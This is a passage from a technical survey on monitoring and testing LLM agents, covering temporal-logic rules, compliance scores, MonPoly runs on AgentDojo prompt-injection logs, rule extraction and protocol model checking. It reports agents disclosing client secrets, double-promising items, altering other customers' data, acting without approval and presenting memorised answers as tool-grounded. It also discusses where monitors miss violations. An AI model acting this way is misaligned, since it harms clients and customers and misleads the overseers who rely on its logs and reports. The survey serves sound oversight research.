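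A monitor can therefore stop a violation of a safety property as it happens, but has to wait until the run ends to check a liveness property. Once the run is over, the log is complete, so both have a definite answer. For this reason, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses a version of temporal logic for finite sequences.

A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. The rule "Buyer must eventually report" can't fail while the run continues, because Buyer could still report. If the rule is instead "Buyer must report within two events of the order", it fails once two events pass without a report. The step limit for endless loops also acts as a deadline, which is needed because a finite log isn't enough to prove that a loop will never end.

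### AgentLTL

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, July 2026) turns temporal rules into a score for agents that use tools. The log is a list of tool calls, each with a name, arguments, a result and a position. Basic conditions include whether the agent called a tool, with which arguments, how often, and before or after which other tool. Temporal operators combine these conditions, and variables can range over values found in the log, as in "the agent processed every number that the list tool returned". Users can add their own conditions.

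Before(approval, order) checks whether the first approval came before the first order, and it is false if either is missing. On its own, it would raise a false alarm when Reviewer refuses the purchase and Buyer correctly orders nothing. To avoid this, a user has to make the rule conditional, so that it requires an earlier approval only if there is an order.

Each rule κ has a weight w, and the compliance score of a log is

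C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

Elkoussy and Perez sort the rules into six layers:

| Layer | What the rule requires | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | The agent takes the prescribed branch and avoids the forbidden one | 2.0 |
| Given arguments | Arguments match values stated in the task | 1.5 |
| Whole sequence | All required calls occur in the right sequence | 4.0 |
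| Pairs | One particular call comes before another | 3.0 |
| Counts | The agent calls a tool the required number of times | 3.0 |
| Exact arguments | All arguments are right, including values computed from earlier results | 1.0 |

Exact arguments get the lowest weight because one early arithmetic error makes every later value wrong, which would otherwise sharply lower the score of an agent that followed the procedure.

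For the laptop purchase, we could write three rules, with weights in parentheses: an approval precedes the order (3.0), there is exactly one order (3.0), and the order is for 40 laptops (1.5). Only the approval rule fails, so C = 1 − 3/7.5 = 0.6. If we add ten easy rules that the team satisfies, each with weight 1.5, C rises to 1 − 3/22.5 = 0.87, although the team behaved no better. C is therefore hard to interpret without the list of failed rules, which AgentLTL also reports.

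#### Seven models follow a procedure

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of procedure, with up to 50 required calls. In one type, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends even numbers to one tool and odd numbers to another, and adds up the results. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names such as "tool_a", so the agent can't guess the procedure from them. A program carries out each procedure correctly and derives the rules from that reference run.

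The agents worked either without enforcement or under one of two kinds of enforcement. With warnings, the software blocked a call that broke a rule and told the agent why, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. With termination, the software ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Correct answers | Whole-sequence checks passed | Compliance, unaided | With warnings | With termination |
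|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99% | 62% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43% | 69% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83% | 45% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51% | 29% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 15% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 33% | 11% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56% | 12% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |

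(The first three columns of figures describe unaided runs.)

DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right but passed only 15% of the whole-sequence checks, so checking only its answers would have missed most of its departures from the procedure. Many of those departures were probably harmless. Elkoussy and Perez observe that models often sent calls together when the procedure listed them one after another. This makes no difference with arithmetic tools that have no side effects, but in a purchase, sending an order together with the request for approval would break the company's rule.

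Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models, but correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Termination left three models less compliant than they had been unaided, because an agent can't recover from a mistake once its run has ended. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping an agent halfway through a real transaction can leave records inconsistent. On customer-service tasks in τ-bench, Dantas and colleagues found that blocking stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. This finding comes from a single study.

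#### Does the answer come from the tools?

AgentLTL's grounding check requires every entity in the final answer to occur in some tool result:

∀e ∈ entities(answer): e ∈ entities(tool results).

Entities here are identifiers, file paths and numbers. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public Python projects, and gave them tools to list folders and read files. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly and Gemma-4-31B 48.8%, but none of these correct answers passed the check. The models had apparently relied on memory from training. The share of correct answers fell from 52% for the most popular projects to 24% for the least popular, which fits this explanation, though the projects also differed in size and complexity.

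The check fails an answer that names even one entity the tools never returned, so it could be too strict. But a model judge that read the same logs was stricter, accepting 6.4% of the answers as supported, while the check accepted 20.9%. Part of this gap comes from refusals, because an answer that names no entities passes the check automatically. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, most of the additional passes were refusals.

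Buyer's report "ordered after approval" would also pass, because it contains no identifier, path or number. Catching it requires a separate rule that checks the claim against the order of events 3 and 4.

#### Training on the score

Because the score gives partial credit, it can also be used as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 simplified tasks. Half the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the answer and a quarter from similarity to the reference run. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1.

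The model's gains extended beyond its training tasks. On two types of procedure that Elkoussy and Perez had kept out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%, and with unfamiliar tool names they rose from 23.1% to 61.5%. The model still failed every task that combined nested loops with branching. Because the compliance score was only one of three components of the reward, these results don't show how much it contributed.

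All of these experiments concern single agents, and the six layers contain no rules about coordination between agents. A monitor for a team of agents could use the same logic, but the log would need to include messages as well as tool calls.

### The log sets the limit

A monitor can't find an approval that nobody recorded. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, published in October 2026, show what follows from this. They took recorded runs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. An existing monitor called MonPoly then checked the logs against five general rules. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one class of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing devices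 or settings. For deletions, the rule is

□∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a)).

The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). No AgentDojo log contains an approval, so the condition on the right was never true and the monitor flagged every action it recognised as risky, as a list of forbidden keywords would have done. The monitoring software did not cause this, since MonPoly and an independently developed monitor flagged exactly the same 347 attacks in another collection of 483.

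A rule can do better if it uses information that the log contains. For example, an agent may read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money in both a harmless run and an attack. The payee appears among the past transactions in the harmless run, but in the attack the payee's account number appears only in an email. A rule that flags transfers to unknown payees can tell these runs apart, while a rule about transfers in general can't. On the banking tasks, the narrower rule reduced alarms on harmless runs from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The percentages for harmless runs come from only 25 runs of GPT-4o. Across the 700 harmless banking runs from all models in the archive, the narrower rule removed 75 alarms.

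Someone also has to match each tool name to a term used in the rules, and this step introduces errors. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by keywords. At first, the keyword "ack", meant to catch acknowledgements, matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, and the sorting program classified some read-only tools as approvals. Correcting these errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. Across four ways of sorting the tools, the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

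#### What a log must record

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event. The right-hand column applies them to the laptop purchase.

| Fields | What a monitor could check |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Whether the approval was still valid when Buyer ordered |
| Actor | Whether Reviewer, and not Buyer, gave the approval |
| Tool, action | Whether a call placed an order or only asked for a price |
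| Object, recipient | What Buyer ordered, and from whom |
| Source, trust domain | Whether the price came from a trusted catalogue or an unknown web page |
| Approval number, session number | Whether the approval belongs to this order and this run |
| State before, state after | Whether the call changed the order database |

Kekatos and colleagues examined three collections of attacks and risky behaviour. None of them has timestamps, so they demonstrated time limits on logs they wrote themselves. Under a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, MonPoly accepted a data export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export made 48 hours after consent.

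A field for approvals is useful only if someone has a chance to approve. In AgentDojo, the user writes only one message, at the start of the run. In τ-bench, the policy requires the agent to ask for confirmation. The user writes about seven messages per run, and 52.5% of 1,980 logs contain explicit permission before the agent changes a record.

The two fields for state help when a tool's reply differs from what the tool did, a problem that *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out. If the connection fails after the supplier has received Buyer's order, the log shows an error. Buyer tries again, and the company gets 80 laptops. A monitor that counted confirmed orders would find only one, but comparing the supplier's records before and after each call would reveal both.

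For a team of agents, the log must also record every message with its sender, recipient, and times of sending and receipt. The lost encryption requirement shows up only in the text of event 2. If Searcher's proposals had a fixed field for disk encryption, a monitor could flag an empty field. With free text, the monitor could search for the word "encryption", but it would raise a false alarm if Searcher had named a specific encryption product instead.

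### Messages between agents that negotiate

Negotiation messages fit easily into fixed fields, because offers consist of prices, quantities and deadlines. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026), Albayaydh and Zhao place a checking program between two agents. It tests each message, before the other agent receives it, against invariants, conditions that must hold throughout the exchange. For example, turn numbers must rise by one, the deadline must not change, and the shares of a good that the agents propose must not add up to more than the whole. If a message breaks an invariant, the program returns it to the sender. It lets valid but suspicious messages through with a note, for example when an offer is worse for the sender than its previous one.

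In Albayaydh and Zhao's main experiment, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A twice as highly as B, and the other had the opposite preference. Giving each agent its preferred good yields a total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally yields only 300. The experiment included 30 negotiations per condition on two Llama models. With a fixed message format, every negotiation ended in a deal, with or without the checking program. Valid messages didn't ensure good deals. The checks barely changed the average value, which went from 76% to 78% of the maximum for the smaller model and from 84% to 83% for the larger one. They did make the smaller model's results less variable, reducing the standard deviation from 0.152 to 0.083.

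A deal can also break a constraint that the agent's own client has set. In Liu's benchmark, the client sets a limit the agent must never go past and a stricter threshold past which the agent must ask before accepting a deal. The client may also forbid the agent to share certain facts or documents. Programs check all of this from the log without a model judge. Of the 13,755 agreements the 17 models reached, 48% came from runs with at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The share ranged from 18% for Gemma-4-26B to 96% for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

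One agent wrote that its client would file a complaint unless the two sides agreed "at or above $145", and the other side paid exactly $145. In some runs, the client tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements reached after that met only the old limit. A monitor has to compare each deal with the latest limit, so the log must record every change to it.

Counting deals ranked the models nearly the same way as Liu's stricter score (rank correlation 0.90). The count is therefore a reasonable way to compare these models, though it is poor for deciding whether a particular deal is acceptable. Liu's checks find disclosures by searching for distinctive values and wordings. They miss paraphrases, and Liu has not validated the checks by hand, so the 48% is uncertain.

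The purpose of a rule determines whether to check each message or only the final deal. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) applied arithmetic and budget checks to 1,403 contract proposals and found 160 over budget. None of the 159 contracts the agents accepted was over budget, so the agents had dropped or corrected every such proposal. Four accepted contracts contained arithmetic errors.

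Other violations only show across several conversations. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a marketplace where agents buy and sell for their users. When the instructions included sales targets and deadlines, 170 completed sales were linked to a seller's violation, and in 161 of them the seller had also promised the item to another buyer. Each conversation looks like a normal sale. With a log of all the seller's conversations, a monitor could apply the rule

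□∀x,b,c ((promise(x,b) ∧ ◆promise(x,c)) → b = c),

so that whoever receives a promise of item x must be the same buyer each time. The rule would need an exception for promises that the seller had properly withdrawn.

Some checks need information that no message contains. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, an agent's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to it. The item was worth 90 to one agent and less to the others, and that agent won all 30 auctions with each model. The larger Llama model bid exactly 90 every time, while the smaller one did so once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. An agent that bid 100 would pay 95 for an item worth 90 to it if a rival bid 95. A monitor can't detect this error from the result of the auction, and can detect it from the bid only if it knows the agent's private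 valuation.

Software can enforce a rule about an action as well as check it. Liu added a guard to Qwen3.5-9B that blocked binding steps the client had not authorised. The guard prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but the agent disclosed its client's secrets as before because the guard did not inspect messages.

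## Where do the rules come from?

A monitor can only apply the rules it has. Without a rule requiring Searcher to pass on every requirement, the monitor will accept event 2 of the laptop purchase. A wrong rule will make it flag runs in which the agents behaved well.

People can write the rules themselves, or a program can derive them from material that already exists. For the laptop team, each source could yield a different rule:

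| Source | Possible rule | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person who writes rules | Approval comes before the order | The person forgets a rule |
| A design diagram | Buyer orders only after a message from Reviewer | The team has changed since someone drew the diagram |
| The agents' prompts | Buyer asks Reviewer before spending money | The wording is vague |
| The source code | Searcher sends Buyer a model and a price | The rule repeats the developer's mistake |
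| General knowledge of purchasing | Nobody approves their own order | The company may have no such rule |

### Rules from people and their designs

Kohl and colleagues write their rules by hand as assertions, which are statements that must be true of the recorded run, such as "the agent called the order tool once". If an assertion is false, the test stops with an error. Because a language model may reply differently each time, the test can replace it with a mock, a stand-in that gives fixed replies. A mock lets a developer see what the rest of the system does with a malformed order, for example, but not how often the real model would write one.

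Before language models, agents were ordinary programs, and developers often drew up a detailed design first. Many were belief-desire-intention agents, which choose among ready-made plans according to their goals and their beliefs about their surroundings. Zhang, Thangarajah and Padgham used such designs to test the parts of an agent separately. In *Model-Based Test Oracle Generation for Automated Unit Testing of Agent Systems*, Padgham, Zhang and colleagues (2013) also generated the oracle, which decides whether a test passes, from the design. They ran 19 kinds of check on 14 agent systems and raised over 400 issues, more than 70% of which pointed to a real problem in the design or the code.

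When a program departs from its design, the mistake may be in the design. Suppose a diagram shows Buyer ordering straight after Searcher's proposal because someone drew it before the company introduced approvals. A correct run, which waits for approval, would look like a violation, and the fix would be to update the diagram.

A run can also satisfy a rule that never applied to it. *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2022) takes its rules from acceptance criteria, the conditions under which a customer would accept software. It distinguishes three faults: a rule's trigger never occurs, the trigger occurs but the rule's preconditions don't hold, or the trigger occurs and the preconditions hold but the agent does the wrong thing. A monitor for "no order before approval" reports only the third. If Buyer never orders anything,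 the rule holds, but the run provides no evidence that Buyer follows it.

For this reason, testers also measure coverage, the share of permitted behaviour that their tests have tried. By 2010, researchers had defined several such measures for agents' messages. Suppose Reviewer may answer a request by approving it, refusing it or asking for changes, after which Buyer sends a new request. In one test, Reviewer approves at once. In another, Reviewer asks for changes and then refuses. Together, the tests include all four kinds of message and all four possible pairs of consecutive messages. But even if Reviewer asks for changes at most once, there are four complete paths, and the tests cover only two. They would miss a Buyer that gets approval for a changed request and then orders the original version.

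### AgentPex: rules from the prompt

Writing rules by hand takes a lot of work. The makers of τ²-bench wrote 1,145 criteria for the 93 tasks used in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), about 12 per task. The paper's tool, AgentPex, instead takes rules from the instructions the agent already has.

The first stage converts a log into a common format with three parts: the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools, and the sequence of messages. In the second stage, a language model extracts rules from the prompt and the tool descriptions. It may extract only what they state explicitly. For the airline agent, it produced 68 rules about what the agent writes and 36 about the sequence of its steps. The rules fall into four types:

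- Output rules govern what the agent writes, for example "Do not give subjective recommendations or comments."
- Transition rules govern the workflow. One allows only one tool call at a time and forbids the agent to write to the customer in the same message.
- Forbidden pairs are tools that the agent must not use one after the other, such as sending a compensation certificate and then cancelling a reservation.
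- Argument rules restrict what the agent passes to a tool. A payment method, for example, must exist in the customer's profile.

The model also uses the customer's request to predict a plan, which is a sequence of tool calls, and the final state that the plan should produce.

In the third stage, language models compare the log with each group of rules and give scores S from 0 to 100. AgentPex combines them as

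S_final = min(lowest critical score, Σ wᵢSᵢ / Σ wᵢ),

where the weight w is 3 for critical groups, 2 for important ones and 1 for the rest. Output rules and the predicted plan are always critical, so a high score elsewhere can't make up for a low one there. An evaluation costs about two cents per log.

In one run, a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to cancel any duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and τ²-bench gave it a perfect score. AgentPex found four subjective or overly polite phrases, including a remark that the itinerary "now makes more sense". It also found that four messages combined text with a tool call and that the agent had not looked up the reservations again after cancelling. The four phrases lowered the score for the output rules to 85, which capped the score for the whole run at 85.

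#### How serious are the violations?

Sharma and colleagues evaluated 424 logs of three models from 2024 and 2025: 140 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 144 of GPT-4.1 and 140 of o4-mini. Of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

AgentPex counted 723 violations in Claude's logs, and 449 of them were messages that combined text with a tool call. The policy forbids this, but it is often hard to see whom it would harm. For example, Sophia had already asked for the cancellations when the agent wrote that it would proceed and cancelled in the same message. The same breach would be serious if the agent announced a success before the tool had replied. Neither the count nor the 83% figure distinguishes between these cases.

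The scores can rank models in the wrong order for a particular use. o4-mini had the highest average score, 62.9, compared with 62.6 for GPT-4.1 and 57.6 for Claude. But it was the only model that changed accounts without a required identity check, which it did seven times. It never combined text with a tool call, while GPT-4.1 did so 29 times. A bank would probably prefer hundreds of messages combined with tool calls to seven account changes for unidentified customers. The prompt listed both rules but not their relative importance, so someone who knows the business has to add that.

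Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a low rule score predicts a failed task. The score for output rules averaged 56.9 in failed runs and 70.2 in successful ones. Its ROC-AUC was 0.680, meaning that a randomly chosen failed run had a 68% probability of scoring lower than a randomly chosen successful one, where 50% is chance. Flagging every run that scored below 65 caught 48% of the failures. The rule score is therefore a poor substitute for checking the outcome. Weak prediction is not a reason to avoid using it alongside the outcome, because a score that predicted the outcome perfectly would add nothing to the task-success metric.

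### AgenTest: rules that nobody wrote down

Some important rules do not appear in any prompt. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice asks an airline agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds it and charges Bob's credit card. The prompt requires the agent to identify the customer, and the tool accepts a reservation number, but neither states that the reservation must belong to the person asking. AgentPex extracts only explicit rules, so it would have no rule for this.

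AgenTest also reads the prompt and the tool descriptions, then asks a language model which further rules would normally apply in such a business. It discards inferred rules that refer to something the system doesn't record. For example, it dropped a rule that all passengers must be "eligible to travel" because the airline's data contain nothing about eligibility, so no log could show a violation.

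The remaining rules take the form "given these conditions, when this happens, then the agent must or must not do that". Deriving the prohibitions requires some logic. The airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours (C₁), the airline cancelled the flight (C₂), the ticket is in business class (C₃), or insurance covers the reason (C₄). The agent must refuse only if all four conditions fail:

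¬(C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ C₃ ∨ C₄) = ¬C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ ∧ ¬C₃ ∧ ¬C₄.

A test that only made the booking older than 24 hours could raise a false alarm, because the customer might have suitable insurance. AgenTest therefore sets up a database and a simulated customer that together fail all four conditions.

From the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-bench, AgenTest produced 551 rules. Human annotators judged 88.0% of them correct, with clear differences between the sources:

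| Source | Rules | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | 68 | 100% |
| System prompt | 261 | 91.2% |
| General knowledge | 222 | 80.6% |

Nearly one in five rules from general knowledge was wrong, so a company that used them without review would get false alarms. But if it left them out, some failures could go undetected. Quan and colleagues found cases in which agents changed another customer's data. They traced these cases to rules that the prompt had left implicit, and none of the three existing approaches they tried exposed such a case.

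People reviewed the logs and found that agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash had broken 89 of the rules and those running on Qwen-3.8-Flash had broken 121. In about 60% of the runs with a violation, the final state showed no visible trace of it. Quan and colleagues excluded the rule against combining text with a tool call because the two models broke it in 69.3% and 32.2% of ordinary test cases, respectively, whatever the test was about.

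Finding these violations took varied customer behavior as well as good rules. When the simulated customer just stated the request and answered questions, the tests exposed only 6 of the 89 violated rules on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They exposed the others when the customer made the case harder, for example by consenting before the agent had listed the details or by narrowly missing a condition. *No Attack Required* (2026) describes a similar search for agents that load written instructions for particular jobs. The search turns each prohibition into a forbidden pattern in the log, then looks for ordinary requests that lead the agent to produce that pattern.

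### FLARE: rules from the source code

AgentPex and AgenTest both deal with one agent serving a customer. In a team, some of the rules are in the program that connects the agents, which decides who may speak and when the run ends. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, extract rules from this program as well as from the prompts inside it. FLARE works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the source code and writes a specification. It covers the relations between agents, the conditions for ending the run, each agent's tasks and the use of tools.
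2. A model lists what each agent could do and the orders in which the agents may act. The list includes faulty behaviour, such as drifting away from an assigned task.
3. FLARE runs the team many times under different conditions. It may give one agent a different language model, or change how random its output is. If the agents have no fixed order, it may also change the order in which they start. Changes that lead to new behaviour become more likely in later rounds. The text of the task stays the same during these changes, because a different task could make the specification inapplicable.
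4. One model compares the logs with the specification, and a second reviews the violations it reports.

ShortsMaker, a team of four agents that produces short videos, shows what this can find. A script writer supplies the text, a voice actor and a graphic designer work from it, and a director combines the results into a video and then ends the run. But the program did not let any agent take two turns in a row, so after making the video the director could not end the run, and the team got stuck in a loop. A grader that only checked for a finished video could have passed the run.

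FLARE could detect this because two parts of the code conflicted. The director's task was to end the run once the video existed, but the turn setting prevented this. If the developer had also forgotten to give the director that task, the requirement in the specification would have had to come from elsewhere.

#### What the coverage figure includes

Hui and colleagues tested 16 open-source applications of 80 to 550 lines of code. They measured coverage of interactions between agents as the share of permitted orders of agents that occurred in at least one run. FLARE averaged 96.9%, and the best existing tool they compared it with reached 87.4%.

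The figure is easier to reach than it sounds. When a program fixes the order of its agents, there is only one permitted path, so a single normal run achieves 100%. The measure also doesn't cover the content of messages. A laptop run follows the same path from Planner to Searcher to Buyer whether or not Searcher passes on the encryption requirement.

FLARE found 61 failures. Five were crashes, and Hui and colleagues classify the other 56 as specific to multi-agent systems:

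| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task execution | 25 | An agent told to analyse property in Rome used data for Milan |
| Use of tools | 16 | An agent didn't call a tool it needed |
| Ending the run | 11 | The team continued after it should have stopped |
| Relations between agents | 4 | An agent acted out of order |

The description "specific to multi-agent systems" fits the first two rows only loosely, since an agent working alone could also confuse Rome with Milan. By FLARE's own division of behaviour, only the last 15 failures concern the interaction between agents. The existing tools each found between two and six crashes and no other failures. They had no specification to compare the logs with, so these results are weak evidence of how well they explored the applications.

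When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini-3-Pro inside FLARE, the number of failures it found other than crashes rose from 56 to 67. They attribute the increase to Gemini's better understanding of small differences between logs and specifications. However, the model checks only shortened logs. FLARE keeps only sentences from the beginning, middle and end of what each agent writes, so a requirement mentioned elsewhere in a long message would be lost before the check.

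### TraceFix: checking the plan before any agent runs

FLARE found the loop in ShortsMaker by running the team. Some faults of this kind occur only if messages arrive in an unusual order, and a hundred runs may not produce that order. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for such faults in a description of the team's coordination.

Claude Opus 4.6 first reads the task and defines the agents, the messages they may exchange and the resources they share. It then writes out each agent's steps in PlusCal, a language for describing programs that run at the same time. A model checker, a program that explores every state the described system can reach, goes through all possible orders of steps and all choices the agents might make. It checks four properties:

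- The agents never all get stuck waiting.
- No two agents hold the same exclusive resource at once.
- No agent still holds a resource at the end.
- No message remains unread at the end.

If a property fails, the checker produces the exact sequence of steps that leads to the failure, and Claude uses it to repair the protocol.

In one task, seven agents write a survey paper. Four researchers send data to an analyst, who makes the figures, and a reviewer may ask for revisions. In the first version of the protocol, the analyst stopped after handling one request from each researcher. The checker found a 97-step sequence in which the reviewer asked the fourth researcher for a revision, and the researcher sent new data to the analyst after the analyst had stopped. The researcher waited for figures, the reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. Claude changed the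 protocol so that the analyst kept accepting requests until each researcher was done. After a second repair for a similar problem with the reviewer, the checker explored 7.7 million states and found no violation.

Of 48 protocols, 30 (62.5%) passed on the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 easy ones but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. The rest passed after at most four repairs, and the final check took less than a minute for every task.

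#### From the protocol to the run

The agents' prompts include the checked protocol, and a monitor blocks any message or resource use that the protocol doesn't declare. Xia and colleagues compared protocols that had passed the check with earlier versions that had failed it, in 270 runs across 15 tasks. Agents got stuck in 14.1% of runs with the passing protocols, compared with 31.1% with the failing ones, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%.

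Some agents still got stuck because the monitor does not enforce the order of steps, so they can depart from a correct protocol. Xia and colleagues also tried stricter control, using a mediator that handled all messages and shared resources for the agents. With GPT-5-mini, the mediator reduced stuck runs from 8.8% to 4.5%, but the share of runs that met every objective fell from 81.5% to 44.7% because the team couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

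The checker also has no information about the task's purpose. Suppose the laptop protocol had Buyer place the order before Reviewer approved it. No agent would get stuck, no two agents would compete for a resource, and every message would reach its reader. The protocol would pass all four checks and cause the early order every time. Xia and colleagues could add the approval rule as another property, but someone would have to think of it first.

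Repairs can also make a protocol less suited to its purpose. When the checker runs out of time, Claude may simplify the protocol by removing retries or choices. Xia and colleagues found that this sometimes removed coordination that the task needed. In the laptop example, deleting the branch in which Reviewer refuses would leave the checker fewer states to explore, but Reviewer could then only approve.

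### When the specification is wrong

One missing word in an extracted rule can cause a false alarm. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that follow written instructions, gives an example in which the instructions restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar. The extracted rule left out "bulk", so the monitor raised an alarm when an agent moved one appointment. In the main test, the monitor caught 69 of 72 runs with violations and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 acceptable runs (10%).

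A false alarm at least draws attention to the faulty rule. But losing a word can also make a rule too lenient, so the monitor misses violations. If "Reviewer must approve the order" becomes "someone must approve the order", Buyer can approve its own purchase without setting off an alarm.

People can look for such errors by comparing the rules with their source. Sharma and colleagues sampled ten of AgentPex's rules and found that the prompt fully supported nine, while the tenth lacked a condition. They also sampled ten passages of the prompt and found nine of them in the rules; the missing one concerned formatting. Annotators who checked FLARE's specifications accepted 61 of 64 parts. These results are encouraging, though AgentPex's samples are very small. Sharma and colleagues also found no false alarms among 13 reported violations, but if one in ten reports were wrong, a sample of 13 would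 contain no errors about a quarter of the time.

Comparing the rules with their source can't reveal a rule that is missing from both, such as the one that would have protected Bob's credit card. Inferring rules, as AgenTest does, is one way to find missing rules, but it produces more wrong rules to review.

#### Rules that conflict or overlap

Instructions can also contradict each other. Quan and colleagues compared AgenTest with MANTRA, an existing set of tests whose opening instruction told agents to finish the task without asking the user for confirmation. But the airline's policy required confirmation. An agent could obey only one of the two, so Quan and colleagues counted neither choice as a bug.

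Other rules conflict only in certain situations. "Order the laptops today" and "wait for Reviewer's approval" are compatible unless Reviewer is away. Someone then has to decide which rule takes priority. Without that decision, a monitor will flag Buyer whether it orders the laptops or waits.

Overlapping rules distort scores less obviously. AgentPex may classify the ban on combining text with a tool call as both an output rule and a transition rule, and penalise the same message twice. A single wrong argument can likewise break an argument rule, depart from the predicted plan and lead to the wrong final state. Sharma and colleagues suggest merging duplicate rules before evaluation and tracing related violations to a common cause.

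#### Plans that rule out good alternatives

A predicted plan is riskier than a rule from the policy, because it describes only one way to do the task. For Sophia's cancellations, AgentPex expected the agent to look up the customer and the reservations again and to calculate the total refund with a tool. Sharma and colleagues defend repeating the lookups because tools can fail silently. That is a sensible precaution, but an agent that relied on a clear confirmation from the cancellation tool might have done nothing wrong. It could still receive a low score, because the plan is one of the critical groups that can limit the whole score.

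A laptop team that went straight to a supplier under contract would violate a plan in which Searcher compares three suppliers, but not the approval rule. A rule that forbids a pair of tools can also be too broad. Read literally, AgentPex's ban on sending a certificate and then cancelling a reservation would flag an agent that compensated a customer for one booking and then cancelled a different one.

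#### Following a bad specification

Suppose the developer of the laptop team had told Searcher to "send Buyer the model and the price". Event 2 would then be correct according to the prompt, the source code and a protocol derived from them, but Buyer would still not know about the encryption.

To find this fault, a check must compare the agents' messages with the company's request, not with the developer's instructions. One suitable rule would be that every requirement in event 1 must reach Buyer before the order. Only the company can say whether event 1 was complete. If the company needed laptops with a particular keyboard but forgot to ask for them, the team could satisfy every rule and still deliver 40 laptops with the wrong keyboard.

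## What can be checked by comparing runs when the right answer is unknown?

A tester who doesn't know which laptop the team should buy may still know that the choice shouldn't depend on the order of the quotes. If the team buys a different model when it reads the same quotes in reverse order, something may be wrong, and the tester can notice this without a reference answer. Testers call this approach metamorphic testing.

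*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced a way to get more out of tests that a program has already passed. Testers usually investigate the failures and set the passes aside. Chen and his co-authors assumed that the program still contained errors and used each passing test to construct new tests. The method suits the search for hidden failures, which occur only in runs that have passed.

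### How a metamorphic relation works

The sine function is a common example. A tester may not know the value of sin(1), but sin(π − x) equals sin(x) for every x, so the tester can run a sine program on 1 and π − 1 and compare the results. If the program returns 0.84 for the first and 0.79 for the second, at least one result is wrong.

Four terms describe this test:

- The source run is the run on the original input, 1.
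- The follow-up run is the run on the input that the tester derived from it, π − 1.
- The input relation connects the two inputs: x₂ = π − x₁.
- The output relation connects the two results: f(x₁) = f(x₂).

A metamorphic relation combines the last two. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2.

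Whenever the inputs satisfy the input relation R_i, the results must satisfy the output relation R_o.

One of the original examples from 1998 is a program that finds the shortest route from x to y. In a large network, it is hard to check that no shorter route exists. But if traffic can use every road in both directions, a follow-up run from y to x should return a route of the same length. Another follow-up can use the route from the first run. If that route passes through v, the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to its length. Chen and colleagues planted a fault that made such a program overwrite a short distance with a longer one, and both kinds of follow-up exposed it.

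A violation doesn't show which run is wrong. Cho and his co-authors asked GPT-4 whether a sentence implied that a man was performing. It answered that the sentence left this open, but when they paraphrased the input, it answered yes. The first answer was right, because the man could have been playing at home, but someone had to read the sentence to know that.

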